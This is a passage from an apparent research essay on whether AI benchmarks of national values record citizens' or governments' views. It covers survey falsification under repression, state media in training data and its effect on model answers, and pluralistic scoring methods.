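If someone answers 3 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the model answers 7, the score is 1 − 4/11, or 0.64. The models' average scores across all questions and respondents ranged from 0.581 to 0.745.

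These averages are weak evidence of which model is best, because the formula favors models that answer in the middle. If half of a population answers 0 and the other half 10, a model that answers 5 scores as well as one that agrees completely with either half. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral's large model, which tended to choose the midpoint, had the two highest averages. Wightman and colleagues also had to drop eight questions because at least one model never answered them. Most of these concerned controversial topics or particular institutions, so the comparison leaves out some of the questions on which values differ most.

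Differences between groups of people are more informative. Swedes matched the models most closely and Bulgarians least, with a gap of 0.09. Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. Richer and better-educated people also matched the models more closely. Each country's mix of social groups explained very little of the gap between countries.

Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in people's scores, depending on the model. Adding 15 social characteristics, such as education, income and religion, raised this to 28% to 43%. Most of the variation was therefore among people who could have the same nationality and social background. When Wightman and colleagues used only 21 questions about basic personal values, country mattered much less for most models. How national a set of values looks therefore depends partly on whether a benchmark's builder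 asks about the European Union and climate policy or about what kind of person someone wants to be.

### When an honest answer is risky

Countries such as Egypt, Myanmar and China may score low because models' answers are far from what people there think, or because people did not tell the interviewer what they think. Preference falsification means stating a view one does not hold, in public or to an interviewer, because stating one's true view is risky.

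Researchers try to measure it with list experiments, which let people express an opinion without revealing it individually. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, describe one that they ran in Russia in January 2015. Asked directly, 86% of respondents said they supported Vladimir Putin's activities. For the list experiment, the researchers divided the sample randomly into two groups:

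- The control group saw the names of three other politicians and reported how many of them they supported, without saying which. The average was 1.11.
- The treatment group saw the same three names plus Putin's. The average was 1.92.

Because the groups were random, the other three politicians should have been about equally popular in both. The difference, 1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81, therefore gives an estimate of 81% support for Putin. Someone who answered "two" could have meant any two of the four names.

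This privacy makes the estimate much less precise, because differences in how people feel about the other three politicians add noise. The 95% confidence interval ran from 70% to 91% for the list estimate and from 85% to 88% for the direct question, so the five-point gap could easily have been due to chance.

Studies of China have mostly found larger gaps. Robinson and Tannenberg's *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (2018) estimated that direct questions overstated support for the regime by 16 to 22 percentage points. The version they published a year later put the gap at 25 points, according to Nicholson and Huang's *Making the List* (2023). Hickel's *Support for government in China* gives Robinson and Tannenberg's indirect estimate of confidence in the national government as 66%, which would make the direct figure about 91%.

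*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) reports online surveys of about 2,000 people in June 2020 and another 2,000 that November, with quotas for age, gender, income and province. The table below compares its results with Nicholson and Huang's from 2018 and with the Russian ones.

| Country and date | Question | Asked directly | List experiment |
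|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | Trust in the central government | 90% | 77% |
| China, 2018 | Trust in local government | 72% | 67% |
| China, 2018 | Support for removing the presidential term limit | 60% | 37% |
| China, 2020 | Support for Xi Jinping's leadership | about 95% | 65–70% |
| China, 2020 | The government works for the people | 90–94% | about 65% |
| China, 2020 | China's system of government is the best | 85–89% | just over 50% |
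| Russia, early 2015 | Support for Putin | 86–88% | 79–81% |
| Russia, November 2020 to June 2021 | Support for Putin | 63–69% | 40–54% |
| Russia, June 2022 | Support for Putin | 84% | 55–63% |

The term-limit figures leave out people who chose "neither support nor oppose" when asked directly. Nicholson and Huang's list experiment put support among this group at only 44%, so some of them may have been hiding opposition.

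Carter and colleagues also found that direct questions misrepresented ethnic minorities in particular. When asked directly, members of minorities were more likely than the Han majority to say they supported Xi, but in the list experiments, Han support was about 20 points higher than minority support. A benchmark builder who broke down the direct answers by ethnicity to represent minorities would have got the difference backwards.

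### Do list experiments work?

Some of the gaps in the table may reflect flaws in the method rather than fear. Frye and colleagues tested this with placebo lists, which replace Putin with someone Russians have little reason to fear discussing. In March 2021, 56% said directly that they supported the former Cuban leader Fidel Castro, but the estimate from the list experiment was 34%. For Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader who died in 1982, the figures were 61% and 39%.

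Russians were presumably not hiding their opinions of Castro. A more likely explanation is artificial deflation, in which people count fewer items than they should when the list is longer. Putin's gap in March 2021 was about as large as Castro's. In June 2022, a list that used everyday statements instead of politicians gave gaps of 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro. Frye and colleagues think it more plausible that Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested, though they do not rule out some falsification.

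Their results for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny are harder to explain. Direct and list estimates of his support were almost the same, at 22% and 23% in March 2021. His supporters may have hidden their opinion from interviewers, and deflation may then have cancelled out the difference. Or deflation may vary from one politician to another, in which case researchers cannot use a placebo to work out how much to correct.

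The survey could also err in the other direction and overstate Putin's support, because people who support nobody on the list have to answer "zero", which reveals that they do not support him. In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2015) calculated that Putin's support would drop to between 44% and 47% if everyone who answered "one" in the January survey were hiding a zero. They consider this implausible, since many Russians probably did support Putin and none of the others.

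The placebo results weaken the Chinese findings. Carter and colleagues call their list estimates an upper limit on support for the party, because people who fear online surveillance may not trust even a list. But if Chinese respondents undercount longer lists, as Russians seem to, true support could be higher than the estimates. They describe corrections for people who agree with all or none of the items and a check for inattentive respondents, but they do not mention a placebo. They also conclude that falsification is nearly three times as common in China as in Russia, but their Russian data are from 2015, and Russia's uncorrected gaps in 2020–22 were often as large as China's.

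It would still be a mistake to treat the direct answers as accurate. In the same Chinese survey, the gap was 5 points for local government, 14 for central government and 23 for the term limit, which was probably the most dangerous subject. Hidden opposition would produce this pattern, but the estimates are very imprecise, with an interval of 56% to 97% for trust in the central government.

How much this harms a benchmark depends on its answer key. If the builder keeps only the majority view, five of the six Chinese questions in the table have the same answer under both methods. A label that records the share of citizens holding each view would be badly wrong if the list estimates are right. Suppose 70% of citizens trust the government, but 90% tell interviewers that they do. A model would then score perfectly by answering 90% and lose marks for answering 70%. A benchmark built from surveys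 taken under repression can therefore reward a model for repeating the official position, much as one built from state media can.

Robinson and Tannenberg warn that comparisons between political systems may be biased if people falsify their answers more in some systems than in others. List experiments can't fix this for a whole benchmark, because each one needs hundreds of respondents to produce a rough estimate for a single statement, and Liu and colleagues' test has 144 questions. A benchmark builder could use list experiments to find out which subjects are sensitive, then mark answers on those subjects as unreliable or report them separately.

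Public text usually has this fault to a greater degree, because survey respondents have some anonymity and people named in a newspaper have none. In June 2022, after Russia had made public opposition to the war a crime, 16% of respondents still did not tell Levada's interviewers that they supported Putin. Those people's views would be hard to find in Russian newspapers from that month.

### Who and what surveys leave out

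Fear also keeps some people from taking part. In Frye and colleagues' surveys between 2020 and 2022, only 43% to 54% of the people approached cooperated. In June 2022, when 43% cooperated, 84% of those who took part supported Putin. If everyone who refused opposed him, true support among the people approached would be 36%, and if they all supported him, it would be 93%. The true figure is unlikely to be near either extreme, but the usual margin of error of 2 or 3 points doesn't include this uncertainty. This problem is even bigger for text, because almost nobody's opinions reach a newspaper.

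Governments and pollsters may also leave out whole questions. GlobalOpinionQA compares a model with a country only on questions that people there answered, so two countries' averages can cover different questions. Suppose a model's similarity to a country averages 0.9 on 80 ordinary questions and 0.6 on 20 political ones. The overall average is 0.84, but it would rise to 0.9 if the government banned the political questions. Text has the same weakness when newspapers avoid a subject.

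Translation creates a different problem. The World Values Survey translates its questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's population speaks as a first language. Speakers of smaller languages have to answer in another language, if they take part. Even a well-translated questionnaire may not measure the same thing everywhere. Wightman and colleagues cite research by José Alemán and Dwayne Woods, who found that the survey's main value scales were not comparable outside rich, post-industrial democracies. The European Social Survey's questions on personal values have done better in tests of comparability. Newspapers largely avoid translation because journalists write for readers of their own language. But newspapers in two countries rarely answer the same question, so a benchmark builder can't compare them the way a shared questionnaire allows.

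Some people have no firm opinion to report. KorNAT included reworded versions of the same question and discarded all of a person's answers if three or more were inconsistent. This removes careless respondents, but probably also some who were unsure, which makes the public look more decided than it is. Interviewers who insist on an answer instead record opinions that people formed on the spot. The wording of the question can then decide which side has a majority, as polls on abortion and AIDS have shown. Text does not capture weak opinions any better, because people who feel strongly are more likely to write to a newspaper or join a protest.

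### Are surveys too small, too old and written by too few people?

Ju and colleagues chose news partly because questionnaires have few statements, take human labour to write and go out of date. Each complaint is partly right.

Surveys ask few questions, so they can miss important disagreements within a country. Wightman and colleagues had only 47. But a survey benchmark can be larger. KorNAT's 4,000 questions outnumber NaVAB's statements for the United States, France or Germany. KorNAT surveyed 6,174 Koreans, while NaVAB draws on 6.1 million articles, but those articles show what newspapers print rather than what the public thinks.

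The complaint about the age of survey data is stronger. Interviewers collected the latest World Values Survey data between 2017 and 2022, partly during the Covid-19 pandemic, so some answers in a benchmark published in 2026 were almost nine years old. Updating the questions, however, makes trends harder to follow. Liu and colleagues found only 75 suitable questions common to the last three waves. NaVAB's American and German articles are older than the European Social Survey's interviews, although text could in principle be much more recent.

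A few experts write most survey questions, which gives them power over what counts as an issue. Most of GlobalOpinionQA comes from one American organisation, which may not ask about what matters most to people in Senegal or Vietnam. Lee and colleagues similarly criticise earlier work for letting experts choose the topics. They used news to get closer to current Korean concerns, but this moves the choice of topics from pollsters to journalists.

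Survey writers have less power over the answers than editors do. A pollster who thinks abortion should be illegal can write a slanted question, but four fifths of respondents can still disagree. When a pipeline extracts a statement from an editorial, the same newspaper supplies both the question and the answer scored as correct, without any check on whether its readers agree.

Some researchers hope to avoid the cost of surveys by having models play the respondents. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) tested this with two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models received the demographic details of 685 people from each of the European Social Survey's countries and answered 42 questions in their place. According to the paper, they relied on assumptions about the country instead of reproducing individuals' attitudes. A benchmark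 that used such answers as its key would mostly test whether one model shares another's assumptions about a country.

KorNAT's division of labour is more promising. Its respondents answered about 140 questions each on average, which is a lot for one person, but a country could manage it. A builder could repeat the survey every year with new topics from the news and include a smaller set of fixed questions to track changes. Interviewers could also ask people which subjects the questionnaire had missed. In a country where honest answers are dangerous, though, the builder would need to treat the political questions separately.

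## What if the tested models learned from the same official text?

Developers train language models mostly on web text, and governments publish a great deal on the web for free. If the same official articles are in a model's training data and a benchmark's answer key, the benchmark is partly circular, and a high score may reflect exposure to a government's wording rather than agreement with the country's people.

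A model trained on the source articles can score higher by recalling their wording. NaVAB's multiple-choice method marks an item correct if the model gives the original statement S even a slightly lower perplexity than its reversal RS. Suppose a model gives S a perplexity of 20.5 and RS a perplexity of 20.0, and so gets the item wrong. If training on the source article lowered the perplexity of S by 3%, to 19.9, and left RS unchanged, the model would get the item right. In practice the perplexity of RS would probably fall too, because RS repeats most of the words in S, but the words that differ would favour S.

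A model can also absorb an opinion. After training on thousands of articles that praise a policy, it may praise the policy in new words when a user asks about it. A benchmark can fairly count this as agreement with the government, but not with citizens, who may not have written any of those articles.

Ju and colleagues suggest that the higher scores on their English and Chinese data "may be linked to the pretraining language corpus", the text on which developers first train a model. Such a link could mean that models handle those languages better or have already trained on the articles.

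### State text in training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence on how state text affects models. Five of its six studies concern China. The researchers collected state-coordinated media, their term for news that the state scripts or selects. The collection combines 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts with 198,872 articles from the study app Xuexi Qiangguo.

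Xuexi Qiangguo is also one of NaVAB's sources for Chinese values. Both teams got their copies from Hugging Face, so they may have used the same articles. Waight and colleagues treat these articles as a channel of state influence, while Ju and colleagues treat them as a record of what the nation values.

In the first study, the researchers looked for this text in CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. Research assistants checked pairs just above this threshold and judged that at least 85.6% involved copying.

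About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate. Models' exposure to official text is therefore likely to be greatest on political questions, where it is most important for a benchmark to distinguish the government's values from the public's.

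Waight and colleagues point out that matches with state text outnumbered documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. That comparison is a little unfair, because it counts copies of state text on any website but only Wikipedia's own pages. When they also counted copies of Wikipedia's text, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1, which is still large.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. Most of the others mixed passages of state text with other material, so a developer who blocked official websites would miss them. Bergmanis and colleagues, who used CulturaX among other sources, had to filter their Russian text by subject for a similar reason. Other developers may not filter state text, so two models can differ widely in how much of it their training data contains.

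Companies do not publish the training data of their commercial models, so the second study tested what those models had memorised. The researchers chose 1,000 Chinese phrases of 20 words, all especially typical of state-coordinated text. They gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced nearly the same ending. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic reproduced the endings of between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They did this at least as often as they did for common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

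The researchers chose phrases that models were likely to remember, so these percentages do not show how much state text the models memorised overall. Some of the phrases are slogans, such as one about strengthening the "Four Consciousnesses", which a model could learn from many pages without training on any particular article. The researchers also found some memorised passages when they tested random three-sentence extracts from scripted articles, which is better evidence that whole articles were in the training data.

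The project's website has results from repeating the test with ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to *Memorization Evidence*, newer and larger models memorised more. Some of the increase may come from a change in method, since the newer models were explicitly told to continue the text without comment.

### Does state text change a model's answers?

The third study tested this with Llama 2 13b, an older Meta model trained on very little Chinese text. The researchers trained each copy of the model on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics, or web pages from CulturaX that did not match state-coordinated text. They then trained every copy to follow instructions in English and asked it 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government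 than the answer of a model trained without the extra Chinese text.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favourable answers in Chinese almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of text had some effect, but scripted news had the largest. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages both answered yes. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

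This is evidence that the model absorbed opinions, because the questions were not sentences from the articles. It also matters for developers who want to train on NaVAB, since some of its Chinese items come from similar text. But the effect on a commercial model could be much smaller, because the scripted news came near the end of Llama's training, and recent text tends to influence models more. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they cannot tell how closely either version resembles the way companies train their models.

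They therefore looked for the same effect in commercial models by asking political questions in both Chinese and English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers in a common language, without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions. When language models were the judges, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8% with Claude Sonnet to 88.2% with Claude Opus. In the fifth study, the same tendency appeared with questions that real users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

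Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China than English speakers do, and some of that writing may be sincere, so a gap between languages does not prove that state media caused it. Even the lower survey estimates from 2020 put support for Xi Jinping's leadership at 65–70%. The Llama experiment helps separate the two explanations, because scripted news had a stronger effect than ordinary Chinese web pages. However, China censors its internet, so those web pages are not a clean record of public opinion.

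The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to four models, in the official language and in English. For countries that scored low on the press-freedom index, answers in the official language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. For countries that scored high, there was little difference, or the answers in the official language were slightly more critical.

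This correlation cannot establish the cause, because countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including wealth and how much they publish online. The researchers did rule out that models are more positive about every government in those languages, because the pattern appeared for questions about the country itself but not for questions about the United States or China.

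Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of the six studies is decisive alone. They could identify only some of the text that the Chinese state influences, so 1.64% is probably too low. They also could not compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one that had never seen such text. They add in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past.

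### Newer models

Companies had retired most of the models in the paper by the time it appeared, so the project's website repeats the language comparisons with newer models. *Model Audit* covers nine, and all of them answered questions about Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

DeepSeek V4 Pro showed only a small gap between languages, with its Chinese answer judged more favourable to China than its English one 59% of the time, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* deals with this by comparing models with each other in the same language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, at about 40 times the odds of the average model. A benchmark builder who used the gap between languages to detect exposure to official text would have missed the most extreme case.

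The new tests also exclude questions that a model refused in either language, while the original study kept them. According to *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions about the 37 countries and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. If models mostly refuse the most sensitive questions, the results for DeepSeek come from an easier set of questions.

### How much of the web is state media?

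Li and colleagues measured this for many more languages. Their collection, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles covering 136 countries and 114 languages. They took the articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections of web text for training language models. Without duplicates, the total is 58 million, but duplicates matter here because a model trained on the full collection is trained on every copy.

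State media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets that a government controls. Together they supply only 0.2% to 0.6% of the pages in each English crawl. The share is much larger in some languages with little text online:

| Language | State media as a share of web pages | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
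| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

Some outlets have no classification, so the pages that are not from controlled outlets are not necessarily from independent ones.

The Chinese figure isn't directly comparable to the much higher 1.64% in CulturaX. Li and colleagues count pages on state outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues count documents on any website that repeat state-coordinated text. The figures for other languages probably also leave out many copies on other sites.

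The risk of testing models against the same text they learned from is especially high in a language like Uyghur. A benchmark builder who collected Uyghur web pages to record Uyghur speakers' values would get a lot of state media, and models would have learned much of their Uyghur from the same pages. A high score would be weak evidence that a model reflects the opinions of Uyghurs, most of whom live in China, where criticising the government is dangerous.

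Controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, and most of the recent increase came from a loss of independent pages rather than a surge in government propaganda. Around 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady, which raised the controlled share to about 60%. The jump to 93% came after mid-2024, when independent pages fell to a fraction of their previous number and controlled pages changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers opting out of web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training data.

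Controlled outlets' share of all English pages gives a better idea of what a model encounters. In 2013, state media made up 0.36% of pages, and controlled outlets supplied 39% of that, or 0.14% of all pages. The controlled share rose to about 0.4% in early 2017, then fell to 0.18% by 2025 because state media as a whole had shrunk to 0.19%. Controlled outlets' share was only slightly larger in 2025 than in 2013, while independent state media had almost disappeared from the collection.

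The rise is almost as steep with the older 2022 labels, so reclassification explains little of it. Because Li and colleagues give each outlet the same label in every year, relabeling outlets can change the size of a trend but cannot create one by itself.

Private newspapers are opting out too. FDD (2026), a memo from an American think tank, reports that most major legacy news sites block AI companies' crawlers because the companies do not pay for access. State outlets often need subscribers less and can leave their articles open. Newer models may therefore train on increasingly more text from *People's Daily* than from the *New York Times*. If so, their scores on Chinese and American items could diverge even if no opinions changed in either country. This may matter less for NaVAB, whose American articles are old and come from datasets that developers can still download.

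### When a model looks up the answer

A model can repeat state media without having trained on it. Many chatbots now use retrieval, in which a program searches for relevant pages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Li and colleagues tested the effect with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as which country Crimea belongs to. They asked four models the questions in English and in the languages of the countries claiming each territory.

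To measure bias, they compared how often a model agreed with Wikipedia when asked in the language of the country that controls a territory and when asked in the other claimants' languages. If C is the first rate and N the second, the measure is

(C − N) / N.

A model that agreed 80% of the time in the controlling country's language and 40% in the others would score 100%. Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R both scored above 100% when the program retrieved only English-language state media from the country whose language the question was in. State media in the countries' own languages had a weaker effect. When the program searched all claimants' state media together, answers became more consistent across languages.

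Li and colleagues also report that retrieving from state media reduced factual accuracy in 8 of 16 settings and improved it in 2, while retrieving from Wikipedia improved it in 7 of 8. But they count an answer as accurate if it agrees with Wikipedia, so the Wikipedia result is circular in the same way as a value benchmark whose models can look up its sources. The gap between languages is more informative because it depends on how a model's answers change with the language of the question.

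NaVAB's perplexity scores involve no search, but testing a chatbot with search turned on partly measures which pages the search tool finds. According to FDD, those pages are often from state media because prominent Western articles are behind paywalls. A tester can turn search off to measure the model alone, or keep it on to measure what users see. If search is on, the tester can record the pages it retrieves.

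### Did exposure raise NaVAB's scores?

The overlap between NaVAB's sources and common training data does not prove that its scores are too high. Ju and colleagues do not report searching for their statements in training data, and the training data of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 is secret. The statements' wording may also differ from the articles' because GPT-4 extracted them.

Verbatim recall probably could not explain much of a model's score. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the statements, gets all of those right, and would otherwise have got a share r of them right. Memorisation then adds m(1 − r) to its score. If m is 10%, about the highest rate in the original memorisation study, and r is 90%, the gain is one percentage point. Even if the model would otherwise have guessed, making r 50%, the gain is five points. But newer models may memorise more, and weaker forms of exposure could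 lower a statement's perplexity even when the model cannot complete it from memory.

NaVAB's results also contain evidence against exposure as the main explanation. On China's official statements, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B scored far higher than the base version. Meta made the instruction-tuned model by training the base model further, so both models' training included the same web text, and exposure to that text cannot account for the gap. China's scores also do not stand out from the American, British and French ones. Exposure might have raised all of these scores, because the Western sources are public too, but the results do not show that it did.

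### Tests that separate exposure from agreement

Rewording the statements would help to detect recall. A new wording can make an item harder for other reasons, however, so a builder also needs items that the model is unlikely to have seen. The builder could search open training datasets for each statement, as Waight and colleagues did for state articles, and divide the items into those with matching text and those without. If M₁ and M₂ are a model's scores on the matched items before and after rewording, and U₁ and U₂ are its scores on the unmatched ones, the effect of familiar wording is roughly

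(M₁ − M₂) − (U₁ − U₂).

For example, if rewording lowers the score on matched items from 94% to 86% and on unmatched items from 90% to 87%, familiar wording accounts for about 5 points of the 8-point drop on matched items. The two groups should cover the same subjects, because items about political leaders are more likely to match. Open datasets are only a rough guide to a commercial model's training data.

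The builder could also draw unfamiliar items from articles published after a model's training ended. But Chinese officials reuse standard phrases, so a new article may contain wording that is ten years old. The builder would need to check these items for overlap with older text too.

Rewording or new articles would not remove an opinion that the model had absorbed. To avoid this problem, the answers must come from a source other than the government's text, such as new interviews with citizens whose results are not yet online. Published surveys are less safe because a model may have trained on the results.

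The most direct test would adapt the Llama experiment. A researcher could train one copy of an open model on the articles behind a benchmark and another on different articles about the same subjects. Both copies would then answer the benchmark's questions and unpublished survey questions on which the government and most citizens disagree. If the copy trained on the source articles improved on the benchmark but moved further from the citizens' answers, its higher score would reflect exposure to the government's text.

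## How can a benchmark show whose voice it records?

A ministry's press releases are not a survey, but a builder can still be honest about a benchmark made from them. To do so, the builder has to tell readers that the answers come from the ministry and give them a way to check how much this affects the scores.

The simplest step is to name the source in both the paper's title and the name of the score. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works on how models handle human disagreement and argues that a claim of success must state "whose preferences define success". A benchmark could do this by calling its score "agreement with German government statements, 2025" instead of "German values". Naming the source only in the paper's title is not enough, because people quote scores without the title. CAISI's "CCP alignment score", for example, includes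 the party's name.

A good label also gives the test version and names whoever wrote the answer key. CAISI enlarged its question set between its evaluations of DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking, and warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. CAISI also decided which party narratives counted as misleading, so a full label would name both the agency and the party.

To label sources precisely, a builder has to split mixed collections into smaller sets. Most benchmarks are large enough for this. If Ju and colleagues divided NaVAB's 1,892 American official statements into four equal sets by outlet and period, each would have 473 items, enough to measure a score of 90% to within about 3 percentage points. The bigger drawback is probably less publicity, since "agreement with the Chinese foreign ministry" sounds less important than "Chinese values".

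### A record for every item

A title describes the whole answer key, but the items in it can come from very different people. For each item, a builder can record the date, the speaker, the speaker's role, the outlet and who controlled the outlet at the time. For Stefanie Hubig's remark that abortion has no place in criminal law, the record would show that a Social Democratic justice minister was giving a personal opinion. Without that record, a user could mistake the remark for the position of a government whose senior partner rejects decriminalisation.

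Records of who made each statement in CIVICS let Pistilli and colleagues see that chatbots' disagreements over the statements varied with the source. Wu and Bodhwani suggest also recording who proposed each viewpoint, who validated it and where the validators disagreed.

NaVAB's pipeline already prompts GPT-4 to name the speaker, so its builders would only have to publish the answer. Control categories take more work, because they can change from year to year. For private citizens, a builder should record a role, such as "patient" or "shop worker", instead of a name, because a searchable list of who said what could endanger people in a country that imprisons critics.

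### Swapping the source

A builder can test how much the choice of source matters by scoring the same model answers against two answer keys. In the example below, the country and the numbers are invented. One key comes from the government's press releases, and the other from the majority answers in a survey of the country.

| Statement | Model | Government key | Survey key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retirement age should rise to 68 | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
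| Military service should be compulsory | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Shops should be free to open on Sundays | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Petrol tax should increase | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Same-sex couples should be able to adopt | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Hospitals should publish waiting times | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Prisoners should be able to vote | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |
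| Primary schools should teach a foreign language | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| The minimum wage should rise with prices | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| The voting age should fall to 16 | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| **Score** | | **8 out of 10** | **5 out of 10** |

The same model scores 80% on this country's "values" under the government key and 50% under the citizen key. The difference comes from the top five items, because the keys agree on the rest. On those five, the model's answers match the government key four times and the citizen key once.

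A builder should report these disputed items separately, because equal totals can be misleading. If the keys gave opposite answers on four items and the model matched each key on two of them, the two totals would be equal. They would also be equal if the two sources never disagreed.

The test can reuse the model's existing answers, but it needs a second answer key for the same questions. The easiest way to get one is to survey a sample of citizens on the benchmark's existing statements.

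### Keeping both sides of a disagreement

NaVAB's Conflict Reduction deletes the less common of two conflicting statements. Work on pluralistic alignment takes the opposite approach and tries to make models represent people's disagreements. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three forms of it:

- Overton pluralism means presenting every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
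- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a particular perspective when told to.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population does.

A benchmark for Overton pluralism would check whether a model explains all the main positions on German abortion law. One for steerable pluralism could tell the model to answer as a CDU voter and compare its answers with what CDU voters say. One for distributional pluralism would check whether the model supports legal abortion about 80% of the time.

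Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, tested eight models for Overton pluralism by surveying 1,208 Americans recruited to match the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant wrote a short opinion on three of 60 questions, rated how well each model's answer represented it, and voted on at least ten other participants' opinions. A program grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model counted as covering a viewpoint if the people in that group gave its answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

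On gun control, this produced six viewpoints. Suppose an answer covers only the view that laws should be stricter, held by 61% of participants, and a mixed position, held by about 5%. It scores 2/6, or 0.33, if all viewpoints count equally, and 0.66 if each counts in proportion to its supporters. The eight models, which newer ones have since replaced, averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on the equal count. The best answers from all eight together covered only 0.69.

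This design has no single right answer, so no one has to be left out. But it needs new human ratings for each new model. To save money, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings on 15 of the questions, and its predictions ranked the models in nearly the same order as people's ratings did (rank correlation 0.88).

Taking viewpoints from existing discussions is cheaper. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) splits what people wrote into separate claims and checks how many a model mentions. It found that models mention fewer claims once a user reveals a belief, so a builder should state whether the test prompts reveal one. But the people who choose to join a discussion may not be typical. Models are also poor at counting opinions, and they overestimated the number of distinct viewpoints in *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark of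 opposing arguments.

Wu and Bodhwani found no work in the literature up to October 2026 that met their criteria for testing Overton pluralism separately for different countries or social groups.

### Percentages instead of one answer

With distributional labels, a builder can score a model by its distance from the survey percentages. A simple measure is total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|.

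P(y) is the share of the model's answers that are y, and Q(y) is the share of people who give that answer. The result is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match.

Suppose 55% of citizens agree with a statement and 45% disagree. A one-answer label turns this into 100% and 0%, which is ½ × (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45 away from what citizens think. The label and the survey then reward different models:

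| How often the model agrees | Score on the one-answer label | Distance from citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 55% of the time | 0.55 | 0 |
| 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The model that answers 50–50 is very close to the split among citizens but scores at chance on the label, and the model that matches citizens perfectly scores only slightly higher. To get full marks, a model has to choose the labelled answer every time, which leaves out the view of 45% of the population.

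But a small distance isn't always impressive. Flipping a coin would also give a distance of 0.05 on this question, though it would give 0.40 on one that split citizens 90–10. A builder should therefore include questions with many different splits and publish the coin's average distance beside the model's. Sampling error also matters because, if the survey's margin is 3 points, the 50–50 model's true distance could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.08.

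The total can also hide the loss of a minority's answer. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of people who split 70–20–10 over three answers and a model that splits 70–30–0. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. They recommend reporting such omissions separately. They warn that a model's probabilities for each option, its sampled answers and the percentages it states when asked are different measurements. Durmus and colleagues used the probabilities and Liu and colleagues used the stated percentages, so their scores are not interchangeable.

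One-answer labels may hide an effect of how developers train chatbots. Sorensen and colleagues compared several older models before and after the training that makes them follow instructions and human preferences, using Jensen–Shannon distance, another measure that is 0 when two distributions match. After this training, the distance between Google's Gemma and German survey answers rose from 0.35 to 0.51, and the distance also rose in almost all the other comparisons. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one option can still score well against one-answer labels.

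They also suggest that training a model on more text from a population should improve how well it represents that population. That seems optimistic for national opinion, since the text may come mostly from officials and journalists. HyperCLOVA X's results on KorNAT are also evidence against this suggestion.

### Taking only the topics from the news

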